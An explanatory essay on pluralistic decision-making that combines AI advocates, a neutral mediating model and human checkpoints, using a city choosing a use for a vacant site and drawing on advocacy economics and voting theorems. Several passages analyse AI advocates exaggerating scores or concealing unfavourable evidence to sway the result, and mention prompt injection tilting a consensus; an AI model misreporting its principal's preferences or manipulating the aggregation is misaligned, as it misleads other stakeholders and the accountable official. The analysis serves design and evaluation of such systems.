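# Combining AI Advocates, a Neutral Mediator and Human Checkpoints in Pluralistic Decision-Making

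## The parts of a hybrid design and what each is for

A hybrid design is a decision system that combines partisan AI agents, a neutral mediating model or aggregation rule, and human checkpoints. Each partisan agent, or advocate, argues for the interests or views of one person or group, or for one viewpoint. The person or group an advocate represents is its principal. The mediating model, or an aggregation rule such as a voting method, turns the advocates' submissions into one draft, recommendation or decision. At a human checkpoint, a named person can inspect, correct, approve or reject what the system has produced.

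Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, suggest that AI representatives could work in citizens' assemblies, corporate feedback sessions on new products and self-organised public discussions. People's values conflict there, but the group still needs one outcome. Designers hope that advocates will represent the conflict better than a single model would, while one identifiable party remains accountable for the result.

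Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people can live together without shared goals because societies have mechanisms for resolving conflict. Some of their disagreements will persist whatever arguments are made, so an AI system that aims at one common set of values may impose one group's values on the rest. This is a reason to keep the conflict in view and have some procedure for handling it, but it does not yet favour AI advocates over, say, a public hearing.

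### Origins

Proposals for software that represents citizens go back at least to 2005, but most later work cites a version called "augmented democracy", which Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, dates to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. Each citizen would have a digital twin, a software model that predicts how that citizen would vote on a bill before parliament. The citizen could correct the twin's predictions or swap its algorithm for another. Hidalgo's argument starts from the poor record of online direct democracy. In Madrid, a city of millions, only a few proposals on the city's participation site ever drew more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that people lack time and attention rather than ways to communicate. The trials he proposes would be unofficial and non-binding, and they would need no mediator because the system adds up predicted votes.

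Language models have since made such twins practical to build. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained several models on the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies. The models predicted a volunteer's other choices better than the assumption that people always side with their preferred candidate's programme. An advocate would also need to argue the person's case, which takes more than predicting their choices well.

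The word "advocate" comes from a separate debate about consumer markets. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) feared that the companies that dominate search and shopping would also control the AI agents that act for their customers, so they called for "agent advocates" controlled by the user. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves back and forth between principals as a matchmaker does. In a hybrid design, the advocate is a representative and the mediating model is a go-between. Kapoor and colleagues also grade intermediaries by how much they shape the relationship they mediate. A mediating model that chooses a draft's wording and options shapes that relationship considerably, even under neutral instructions.

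Human mediation has long used similar roles. New Jersey Courts' *What are the roles of counsel and litigants in mediation?* describes lawyers as advocates for their clients, who take an active part in settling the terms. The mediator has no power to impose a solution. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026) and traced their work from interviews before the session, through private talks with each side, to the drafting of an agreement. Unlike a mediated agreement, which a party can refuse to sign, a city's decision binds people who never agreed to it. A hybrid design for public use therefore needs an official's approval and a way to appeal.

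### A city and a vacant site

Suppose a city owns a vacant site and must choose whether to turn it into a park, a covered market or an after-school centre. Residents of the surrounding streets, traders from nearby shops and families at the local school all have a stake, and the city gives each group an advocate. The head of planning will decide.

The process starts with an AI agent interviewing each principal, through a spokesperson or a sample of members, about what the group wants and why. The residents ask for the park, and further questions reveal that they mainly fear noise late at night. That fear counts against a market that trades until eleven but hardly against one that closes at six. Many of the human mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed also use open questions to find the interest behind a demand. Anthis and colleagues put the interview before any group discussion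 partly to keep the first opinions voiced from anchoring everyone else's.

The advocate uses the interview to write a brief that ranks the three uses, gives the group's reasons and lists the compromises the group would accept. The principal reads the brief before anyone else does, since an error in it will affect every later step. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public web platform of the same name, on which each user's agent saves what it learns in a lasting memory file and uses that file to write a short opinion on every new topic. The user can edit the opinion, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

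Next the advocates exchange arguments. The traders' advocate offers early closing, and the school families' advocate replies that a quiet market still leaves pupils with nowhere to go at four o'clock. In the process that Anthis and colleagues built, every agent sends one message per round under an alias, which limits the advantage that talkative or high-status speakers have in human meetings.

The mediating model then drafts a recommendation, such as the market with early closing and a room for after-school clubs. It has neutral instructions and does not act for any party. In the work of Anthis and colleagues, a similar agent called the Policy Writer produces a new draft after each round, so that the agents argue over one concrete text.

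The principals read the draft and correct it. The school families find that the draft has them accepting a clubroom in place of a centre. They never agreed to that, so the model has to remove the claim and reconsider anything based on it. This correction is different from an objection to the result, because the families are the authority on their own position, whatever the best use of the site may be.

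The head of planning receives the draft with the briefs, the messages and the corrections. She can approve the recommendation, send it back, or reject it and choose another use for reasons of her own. Once she has decided, anyone the decision affects can appeal to a panel with the power to reopen it, for instance because the traders' customer forecasts were false.

Working systems cover only part of this path. Anthis and colleagues' process runs from the interview to the Policy Writer's final draft. HABERMOLT has interviews, written opinions and continuing corrections, but it uses a vote instead of the mediating model. Neither includes an official who approves the result or a panel that hears appeals.

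### Variants of each part

Anthis and colleagues gave each agent one person to represent, but they note that an agent could also represent an organisation, a community or a viewpoint such as libertarianism. The choice affects how people can check whether the advocate is doing its job. Gudiño-Rosero points out that researchers can test an individual's twin against the preferences that person has expressed, but a group's twin has to combine differing views and can lose those differences. For Swiss political parties, Gudiño-Rosero built one agent for each lawmaker from the parliamentary record, let the agents of each party deliberate, and treated the connected agents as the party's twin. The city faces the same difficulty on a small scale, because "residents" includes both tenants who fear rising rents and owners who would welcome them, and a single brief for all residents may leave out that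 disagreement.

An advocate for a viewpoint has no principal. It can raise an argument that nobody present would have made, but it has no one to interview and no one to tell it when it has misstated the case. Corrections from principals therefore can't keep it accurate, and someone else must judge whether the viewpoint got a fair hearing.

Some mediating models only draft a text and leave the choice to a person, while others make the decision themselves. This determines whom the advocates have to persuade. The Law Council of Australia's *Guidelines for Lawyers in Mediations* (2025) makes the same distinction for human lawyers, who try to persuade the decision-maker in court but in mediation try to persuade the other parties that a proposal serves everyone's legitimate interests. An advocate facing a model that decides has good reason to write for that model and little reason to move toward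 the other side's position. In the city case, even a model that only drafts has two audiences, since the groups want a text they can accept and the head of planning wants a recommendation she can defend.

An aggregation rule can take the model's place. HABERMOLT uses the Schulze method, a voting procedure that compares candidate statements pair by pair across all the agents' rankings. The agents write the candidates themselves, so no central model controls the wording. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for recommender systems such as those on travel sites. Users, providers and third parties each get at least one agent, every agent submits a ranked list, and a voting rule merges the lists. The Borda count, for example, awards points for each place in a ranking.

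Anyone who has the rankings can recompute a voting rule's result, but a rule can only pick from what the advocates submit. A model can read the reasons behind the rankings and propose terms that no advocate had put forward, such as the clubroom in the market. Forster and colleagues cite one early comparison in which mediation by a language model tended to favour marginalised groups and a voting rule tended to raise total benefit. That comparison tried only one rule, though, and they also cite work in which different voting rules gave very different outcomes. Their own framework is a proposal, so it doesn't show whether a rule or a model is better.

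Human checkpoints can come before, during or after the decision. Beforehand, someone at the city has to decide which groups get an advocate, which uses to consider and what instructions the mediating model receives. These seemingly administrative choices can determine the result, because a group without an advocate has no brief for the model to weigh. During the process, the principals check their briefs and the draft, and the head of planning approves or rejects it. Appeals and any revisions happen afterwards. HABERMOLT depends heavily on later revision, since its agents can join discussions that their users do not know about. Each week, a language model scores an agent's unreviewed actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the platform emails the user the riskiest one. When the user changes something, the platform recounts the votes.

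Every checkpoint takes human attention, and Hidalgo proposed digital twins because that attention is scarce. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect a similar burden in human mediation, where an AI agent would give the mediator one more participant to oversee, explain and sometimes resist. They base this forecast on working through fictional cases built from their interviews.

### Designs that leave a part out

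The hybrid design needs to be compared with an alternative. The simplest is the single-model baseline, in which one AI model receives the same information about all the principals and writes the result without advocates. In the city, one model would interview residents, traders and families and then write a recommendation. Anthis and colleagues included such a process in their experiment. Their Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with simulated people and wrote a policy on its own. Because the process with advocates also included an interview, asking people what they want cannot by itself explain a difference between the two.

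The single-model baseline is also improving. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several models of particular communities and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce several perspectives. If a single model can learn to lay out every side, advocates are worth adding only if they do something more, such as making a stronger case for a neglected interest than a neutral summary would.

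A hybrid design can also use a mediator without advocates, so that people speak for themselves. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements from participants' written opinions and revises them after criticism. No agent can misrepresent the participants, because they write their own contributions. Low and colleagues object that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so this design saves the mediator's time but little of the participants'. Anthis and colleagues' "Direct Discussion" is close to this design. In it, one human debates alongside four agents that play other people, and the Policy Writer does the drafting.

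A decentralised design keeps the advocates but has no neutral mediator, so the agents negotiate among themselves until they agree or run out of rounds. Forster and colleagues collect reasons for caution from earlier studies: agents conform to one another, the first to speak can gain an advantage, and more articulate agents can dominate. They add that when a decision emerges from many exchanges, it is hard to tell who is accountable for it. A central model does not solve all of these problems, since it can also favour the articulate, but it produces a single text that an official can examine at one point in the process.

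Low and colleagues also distinguish their platform from simulations. A researcher can fill a virtual town with AI stand-ins for real people and watch what the stand-ins do, but the people they represent cannot see or correct what they say. Such a system may include advocates and even a mediating model, but without human checkpoints it only simulates a hybrid design, and its results need to be confirmed separately with people.

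### Three kinds of pluralism

"Pluralistic" has at least three meanings in AI research. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined them, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question and no others. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would accept it. They write *W(x)* for the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, so a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M(x) = W(x)*. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance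 between strong and weak positions.

Under steerable pluralism, a model asked to reflect a particular attribute, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a value, must give an answer that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes. An advocate told only to "speak for traders" may well argue like a stereotypical shopkeeper.

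A model has distributional pluralism, relative to some population, if it is as likely to give each answer as a randomly chosen member of that population. Asked many times about the site, it would name the park about as often as people in the city do. Researchers can use standard statistics to measure the gap between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the population's. The definition requires a target population, and a model that meets it reproduces common opinions in proportion even when they are harmful.

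These definitions apply to a model or a whole system, but in a hybrid design each fits one part better than the others. An advocate should be steerable, since it must hold to one view under pressure. The considerations reported in the mediating model's draft should come close to Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism applies to who gets an advocate and how much weight each advocate carries. None of the three describes the final choice. The city can build only one thing on the site, and choosing the use at random in proportion to public opinion would fully satisfy distributional pluralism but would be very hard to defend to the losing side.

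### Four measurable benefits

To test whether a hybrid design represents people better, researchers have to define "better" in measurable terms. Four measures cover most of what the design's supporters hope for: the range of views included, each principal's influence on the result, perceived fairness, and the number of errors caught.

The goal of covering a range of views comes from Overton pluralism. Researchers list the reasonable positions on a question, perhaps by surveying people and grouping their answers. They then count how many of those positions appear in the draft (recall) and how many of the positions in the draft are on the list (precision). However, a language model can easily produce a draft that gives every group a respectful paragraph but recommends the market regardless of what any of them wrote.

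Such a draft lacks influence. Anthis and colleagues had agents divide a budget among four priorities, after finding that open-ended policy statements satisfied the simulated participants too easily to reveal any conflict. They scored how closely the group's final budget matched each person's preferred one by subtracting half the sum of the absolute differences from 100. Someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each priority has differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 80. A high score does not by itself prove influence, because someone whose preferences were already near the group's average will score well without having influenced anyone. Anthis and colleagues therefore varied the agents' instructions at random and observed how the scores changed. For a choice among three uses, the equivalent test is to change one advocate's brief, run the process again and record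 how often the recommended use changes.

Evaluators measure perceived fairness by asking the participants. Research on organisations distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its outcome, and Anthis and colleagues adapted an established questionnaire on procedural justice, with items such as whether the process upheld ethical and moral standards. Because people can rate a process as fair even if it gave them no influence, or as unfair even if it served them well, evaluators also need to measure influence.

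Errors caught is the share of mistakes found and fixed before the decision takes effect. Examples include a brief that misstates its principal's views, a false claim in an argument, or a draft that drops an objection. An attacker may also introduce errors. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which a participant submits text that alters a language model's behaviour and so tilts the consensus. Researchers need to know the total number of errors to calculate the share, so they usually have to plant some. They should also count the sound passages that reviewers wrongly change, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

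A hybrid design could score well on all four and still not make clear who is accountable for the outcome. It has an accountable locus if one identifiable person or body must explain the decision, can change it and bears the consequences when it goes wrong. The head of planning does not meet these conditions if she can only sign the mediating model's draft, or if she has to defend it without access to the briefs and corrections behind it.

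## What formal models of advocacy and voting predict

A head of planning who wants to know the best use for a vacant site could ask one impartial researcher to study every option. Courts and governments often rely instead on people who openly take sides, such as defence lawyers and prosecutors, or separate ministries for industry and the environment. Economists have modelled when this produces better information. Voting theorists have studied the next step, when the groups agree on the facts but still want different things.

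### Why a single investigator may search only one side

The best-known economic case for partisans is Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) contains an earlier, small version. Two causes, A and B, compete for public money. Searching for evidence in favour of one cause takes an investigator effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The decider backs a cause if she has evidence only for that cause. If she has evidence for both, or for neither, she keeps the status quo. Nobody can describe good evidence precisely enough in advance to write it into a contract, so the investigator's pay depends only on the decision.

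Suppose *x* is 0.6 and the investigator earns the same bonus whether the decider backs A or B. If he searches only for evidence favouring A, he has a 60% chance of the bonus. If he searches on both sides, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search costs him another *K* and makes the bonus less likely, because two opposing findings cancel out and he looks as if he had done nothing. Tirole shows that when *x* is above one half, no decision-based bonuses will make a single investigator search both sides. Below one half, such bonuses can work but are expensive. At *x* = 0.4, the bonus has to be 12.5*K*, and the decider expects to pay 6*K* for work that costs the investigator 2*K*.

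Using two advocates solves the problem. Each searches for evidence supporting one cause and earns *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)) if that cause wins and nothing otherwise. An advocate wins when his search succeeds and his rival's fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). His expected bonus is therefore *K*, exactly the cost of his effort, and the decider gets both searches for an expected total of 2*K*.

Relying on advocates can also lose information, because an advocate who finds evidence against his own cause has no reason to reveal it. Tirole gives the example of an environment ministry that learns how costly it is to curb pollution. He expects the status quo to survive in some cases because one side has hidden evidence against its own cause and the other has found nothing. A lone investigator who can hide evidence creates the opposite problem. If he finds evidence for both sides, he hides the evidence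 for one of them so that he has a result to show.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) divides the search for evidence into two periods. If evidence for A turns up in the first, B's advocate can at best secure the status quo. He will keep searching only if the decider pays for that outcome too, and then he is sometimes paid without having done the work. If the advocates take turns instead, the second one's bonus can depend on what the first one found, which avoids this problem, but the decision takes longer or rests on less research. AI advocates that argue over several rounds face a similar problem, since one told only to win the park has no reason to press for early closing once the park is out of reach.

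### When interested parties reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether parties who hold relevant facts will disclose them. In their model a party can withhold a fact but can't lie about it, and under the right conditions one party is enough for the decision-maker to learn the truth. Suppose the traders hold an audited survey of expected customers. The head of planning knows that the survey exists and that the traders want her to believe the figure is high. If they withhold the survey, she can assume the lowest possible figure. Traders with any higher figure then gain by showing it. Only those with the lowest figure stay silent, so she learns the truth either way.

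This reasoning requires the decider to know what information exists and which way the party leans. If she doesn't know whether the traders ran a survey, she can't tell traders who are hiding a poor result from traders who have none. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally solve this problem for an unsophisticated or badly informed decider. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since one side then wants to publish whatever the other hides, or if the decider is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

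Three groups that want different uses for a vacant site are less directly opposed than the two sides in a trial. Contaminated soil, for instance, would raise the cost of the park, the market and the after-school centre. If every group fears that the city would respond to the contamination by selling the land, no advocate has a reason to mention it.

### Whether the premises hold for AI advocates

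The premise about effort mostly fails for language models, which don't need a bonus to search. An operator can instruct a model to search both sides and can check a log of what it retrieved. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, if the decider can reward evidence directly, at *K*/*x* per piece, one investigator does as well as two advocates. On grounds of incentives alone, the theory therefore predicts no advantage for a hybrid design over a single-model baseline. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to contracts that reward information, still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, but a saving on fees matters little when nobody is paying the agents. The original argument would apply again if a developer trained a model by rewarding it according to the final decision, since the training would then work like the decision-based bonus. A single model may also search one-sidedly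 for reasons unrelated to incentives, such as settling on an answer early and gathering support for it, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

An AI advocate may conceal evidence even if it needs no incentive to look for it. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models a decision-maker who picks an adviser with the same goals as hers but a different initial opinion. A wider difference makes the adviser work harder to gather information but pass on less of it. Some difference is still worth having in the model, because the extra work makes up for the lost candour. An AI advocate would do little extra work in response to such a difference, so the case for making it strongly partisan is weaker. Unlike most employers of human advisers, the operator can also require each advocate to list everything it found, including what hurts its case, and compare the list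 with the log.

Advocates built on one base model also tend to miss the same things. If a model overlooks a particular fact 30% of the time, two advocates with independent errors would both overlook it 9% of the time, while two that always fail together would both overlook it 30% of the time. By contrast, Tirole mentions a result by Holmström and Milgrom that favours competition between human agents when their tasks are closely related, because comparing their performance shows who has slacked, so the benefit again comes from policing effort.

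The most important assumption in both models is that advocates present hard evidence, which can be verified. A language model, however, can invent a customer forecast as fluently as it can report a real one. Beniers and colleagues contrast hard evidence with "cheap talk", the economic term for claims that can be made freely and that nobody can check. In Crawford and Sobel's classic model of cheap talk, communication improves as the sender's preferences get closer to the receiver's, so partisanship is a handicap when claims can't be checked.

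In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studied a middle case in which a sender can misreport what she has learned, but only within limits. The receiver treats her claims as sceptically as possible and learns everything she discovered. The sender benefits when her claims are easier to verify, so an advocate with a sound case should want to attach its sources. *A Theory of Advocates* considers repeated dealings. A planner who keeps consulting the same advocate learns how accurate it is, which weakens the advocate's incentive to distort. The city will decide about this site only once, but the same AI advocate may serve in hundreds of cases, and a city could record its accuracy across all of them.

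No source or track record can establish how much the residents value a park, so an advocate's statement about how strongly its principal wants something is cheap talk, even when every fact in the brief is correct.

### One set of values, different winners

Suppose the discussion has narrowed the choice to three plans. Plan A is a park. Plan B is a market that closes early and has a clubroom for pupils. Plan C is a market that trades until eleven, with a full after-school centre above it. Residents make up 45% of the people affected, traders 30% and school families 25%. Each advocate scores every plan from 0 to 10. In this invented example, the honest scores are:

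| Plan | Residents (45%) | Traders (30%) | Families (25%) | Weighted sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: park | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.10 | 0 |
| B: early-closing market with clubroom | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 | 5 |
| C: late market with centre | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4.65 | 0 |

C wins a majority vote, because it is the first choice of the traders and the families, who together make up 55%. B wins if the city weights each group's score by its share of the population and adds the results, or if it chooses the plan whose worst-off group scores highest. Each of these rules has respectable defenders, and none of them favors a named group or plan in advance. But the residents lose badly under majority vote and do tolerably well under the other two rules, so the choice of rule largely determines which plan wins.

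Instructing the mediating model to be neutral doesn't remove this choice. If the instructions name no rule, the model still has to balance numbers against intensity, and nobody at the city will have decided how. Smaller technical settings also affect this balance. If each group counts equally whatever its size, B and C tie at 17 points. If the city keeps the population weights but decides that the families' stakes are more than 2.1 times as high as their scores suggest, perhaps because they have no other childcare, C overtakes B.

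Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, formally define this kind of conflict by calling an allocation problem "non-degenerate" if no single allocation is best by every ethical standard considered. Their standards include total welfare, equality measured by the Gini index, the welfare of the worst-off person, and total welfare with extra weight for disadvantaged people. In the city's case, B is best by the first three, and a conflict appears only when the extra weight for the families exceeds 2.1. Majority vote gives a different result from those three standards because it ignores how strongly people feel.

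In their hospital triage experiment, two agents built on open-weight models negotiated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, that it looked up in reference texts. The other had either no framework or a prompt that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. Chaki and colleagues report that neither agent's allocation was ethically adequate by itself, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. This supports letting opposed agents challenge each other's proposals. However, the design had no neutral mediator or human checkpoint, and the agents represented doctrines rather than people who could have corrected them.

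The weighted sum captures intensity only if the advocates report it honestly. Suppose the residents' advocate scores B at 0 instead of 6. B's total falls to 3.05 and A wins with 5.10, so the residents get a plan they value at 10 instead of one they value at 6. Any score for B below about 4.6 has the same effect.

The other advocates can do the same. If the traders' advocate responds by scoring A at 0 instead of 2, A drops to 4.50, C wins with 4.65, and the residents get the plan they like least. If every advocate gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to the rest, the weighted sum becomes a majority vote. A totals 4.5, C totals 5.5, and B, the compromise that scored best on the honest figures, gets nothing. The worst-off rule can also be manipulated. If any advocate scores B at 0, all three plans have a lowest score of zero and the tie-break decides.

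Having principals check their briefs protects them from an advocate that misstates their wishes, but it doesn't protect anyone else when a principal is happy with the exaggeration. A mediating model with access to the interviews is more likely to notice the exaggeration, since the residents said there that a market closing at six would hardly bother them. This stops working once people learn to exaggerate in the interviews too. Simulations with AI agents have begun to measure how much damage exaggeration does in practice.

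### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Two theorems show that a better voting rule can't remove these difficulties altogether. Kenneth Arrow published one of them in 1951. It concerns rules that combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and always produce a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. The collective order of any two options may depend only on how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No voter may be a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

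Majority voting can fail by producing cycles. If 45% of voters rank three plans A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so every plan loses to another.

The Borda count violates independence. Under the rankings implied by the table, with two points for first place and one for second, C averages 1.10 points per person and B averages 1.00. Suppose one advocate then proposes plan D, a slightly worse copy of B that every group ranks just below B. With four plans, first place is worth three points, so B rises to 2.00 and C to 1.65, and adding D makes B the winner. This is a practical risk wherever agents write the candidate texts. The Schulze method would still choose C here, although it violates independence in other cases.

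The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and can produce at least three different winners. Under any such rule, unless one voter is a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise or whether voters know enough to exploit them. An AI advocate that can estimate the other groups' scores and try thousands of possible ballots is better placed to exploit them than most people.

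Both theorems apply in full when advocates rank a fixed list of options. Arrow's doesn't directly cover scores, because a score carries more information than a rank. The weighted sum in the city's example respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and orders any two plans using only their own scores, but it assumes that a 6 from the residents means as much as a 6 from the families. Amartya Sen showed that if scores can't be compared between groups, Arrow's impossibility result applies again. Scoring doesn't prevent misreporting either. Allan Gibbard proved a more general version of the misreporting theorem that covers any kind of submission, not just rankings. If there are three or more possible outcomes, no dictator and no element of chance, at least one participant will sometimes have no submission that is best regardless of what the others submit.

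That general version also applies to free-text compromises, provided the mediating model always gives the same output for the same input. It implies that no wording of the model's instructions can make honesty every advocate's best policy in every case. Arrow's theorem fits free text less well because it assumes a fixed set of options, while a mediating model can write new ones. Chaki and colleagues conclude from Arrow that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome, and that negotiation between agents "navigates rather than resolves" the constraint. But their one-sentence version of the theorem omits the requirements about possible rankings and cycles, and their agents trade numerical allocations instead of submitting rankings. The obstacle in their experiment is simply that no allocation is best by every standard. If a mediating model produces several drafts and the groups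 rank them, however, Arrow's theorem does apply to that final choice.

Both theorems have exceptions. If the options lie along one line and each group likes an option less the further it is from the group's favourite, choosing the median person's favourite produces no cycles and gives nobody a reason to lie. The city could set the market's closing time this way. The three plans also lie along a line, from A to C, but there the method selects C however much the residents dislike it. The city could instead draw one group at random, with probability proportional to its size, and adopt that group's favourite plan. No advocate would gain by misreporting, but the compromise would never be chosen, since A would win 45% of the time and C 55%.

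### Can one system be fair to several stakeholders?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) go further in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, claiming that aligning a single AI system fairly with several stakeholders is "impossible as such". They refer to a separate manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, for the argument. They name one exception, when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it, in which case what they call "Sen-style paradoxes" cannot arise.

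This alludes to Sen's 1970 proof that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with giving individuals even a small amount of authority. Suppose a summer concert could be held in the residents' hall, held in the school, or cancelled. The residents would rather cancel it, but if it goes ahead they want it in their own hall, where they can end it at nine. The school prefers the residents' hall, then its own building, then cancelling. The residents have authority over their hall, so cancelling ranks above using the hall. The school has authority over its building, so using the school ranks above cancelling. Both groups prefer the hall to the school. Each option thus ranks below another, so no choice respects both groups' authority and their shared preference.

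Sen's result is sound, but it applies equally to a town council, a judge or a committee of AI agents, because it depends on the demands placed on the outcome and not on how many systems produce it. Habib et al. also describe universal alignment as structurally impossible. They argue against the assumption that there is one coherent moral objective for a single reward model, the component that scores a model's answers during training, to represent. That is a good reason to let communities have different models where each can live with its own results, but a city deciding about a single site doesn't have that option.

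King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a paper about a different kind of impossibility. The paper argues that nobody can guarantee the alignment of an AI system with general intelligence, because it will inevitably behave in ways its makers did not predict. The proposed remedy is a population of agents with different goals, none of which dominates. This argument concerns control rather than fairness between stakeholders, but it would also count against a hybrid design in which one mediating model has final authority over the other AI agents.

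The theorems therefore still apply to a system with advocates. Like a single model, a hybrid design turns the preferences of several groups into one plan, which requires weighing one group's loss against another's gain. This weighing happens inside the model in a single-model baseline and inside the mediating model in a hybrid, or openly in an aggregation rule if the city uses one.

Advocates can still change the problem the mediating model has to solve. Plan B exists only because an interview revealed that the residents mainly feared noise at night. A plan that the residents scored at 10, the traders at 8 and the families at 9 would be at least as good for each group as its own favourite, and majority vote, the weighted sum and the worst-off rule would all accept it. Looking for such a plan brings the groups closer to the unanimity that Libert and colleagues exempt from their claim. The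 theorems don't show how often such a plan exists or whether AI advocates are good at finding one.

Another response is to have the groups agree on a procedure instead of a plan. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) calls this the "fair process" view, under which a system may count as aligned if stakeholders consider its way of deciding legitimate. The paper argues that agreeing on a procedure does not remove other sources of misalignment. In the city's case, the groups could accept the weighted sum and still suffer from an advocate that misunderstood its principal. They would also have to agree before seeing the scores. Afterward, the traders and the families would know that majority vote gives them C and would have little reason to accept anything else.

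Any agreed procedure must also work the same way each time, and current models may not. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models as lone agents in three dilemmas, including whether to stop a chemical leak without the required permission. They reworded each dilemma without changing anything morally relevant, raised the stakes in steps, and in some versions added that one option was explicitly permitted and better for everyone. No model passed every consistency test across the three dilemmas. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. These agents worked without advocates or human checks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a mediating model. But if a mediating model is similarly sensitive to wording, an advocate could change the city's decision by rephrasing a brief, without exaggerating anything.

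The theorems apply to the head of planning as much as to the model. If she is allowed to reject the draft for her own reasons, the outcome no longer depends only on the groups' preferences, and she could choose a plan when every group prefers the same alternative. But she can publish the scores, say which rule she followed, and admit that C had a majority when she chose B. A trader who objects can then appeal against the rule, which would be much harder if it were only an unstated tendency of the mediating model.

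## Benchmarks and simulated deliberations without human participants

The formal models leave some practical questions open, such as how often a single AI model overlooks one side of an issue and how much an advocate gains by exaggerating. Researchers can study these questions by having language models play the principals as well as the advocates, which lets them run thousands of deliberations and vary one instruction at a time. Simpler tests measure whether a model covers more views after reading several partisan comments than it does without them, with no deliberation involved.

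### Covering more views

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) combined six small "community models" with one larger general model. Each community model was a copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, further trained on news or social media text from the political left, centre or right. The community models resemble advocates for viewpoints, and the larger model resembles a mediating model, but the community models had no principals and never read one another's comments.

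The larger model's task depends on the kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it reads all six comments and writes a summary. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment. For distributional pluralism, it answers the question separately after reading each comment, which gives a set of probabilities for the possible answers each time. A formula then averages them:

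*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*₁ is the distribution of answers after the first community's comment, *w*₁ is that community's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the city with the vacant site had a community model for each group and weighted each model by its group's share of the population. If the larger model gives the park a probability of 0.8 after the residents' comment, 0.2 after the traders' and 0.3 after the families', the weighted average is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.495. Someone has to choose the weights, and the result estimates how opinion is distributed but doesn't determine what the city should build.

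Feng and colleagues measured coverage using a set of situations, each with a list of relevant values. A separate model checked how many of the listed values appeared in the answer. Answers based on the community comments covered 68.5% more on average. Compared with the strongest alternative, they covered 27.8% more with Llama 2 13B and 50.3% more with an early version of ChatGPT, the two larger models they mainly tested. One alternative told the larger model to reflect diverse values, which often produced a stock "on one hand, on the other" answer. The averaged distributions also came at least 10.9% closer to their targets, although the researchers themselves had set an even split as the target for ambiguous moral dilemmas.

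The benefit depended heavily on how good the larger model already was. In one test, the models had to judge whether a given value supports or opposes an action. Llama 2 scored 39.9% when told to consider diverse values and 71.2% with the community comments, while ChatGPT went from 85.1% to 85.5%. With "either" as a third answer, ChatGPT's gain was larger than in the two-answer version, from 65.9% to 73.0%. Both models are several generations old, so the 68.5% figure is a poor guide to what the same arrangement would add today.

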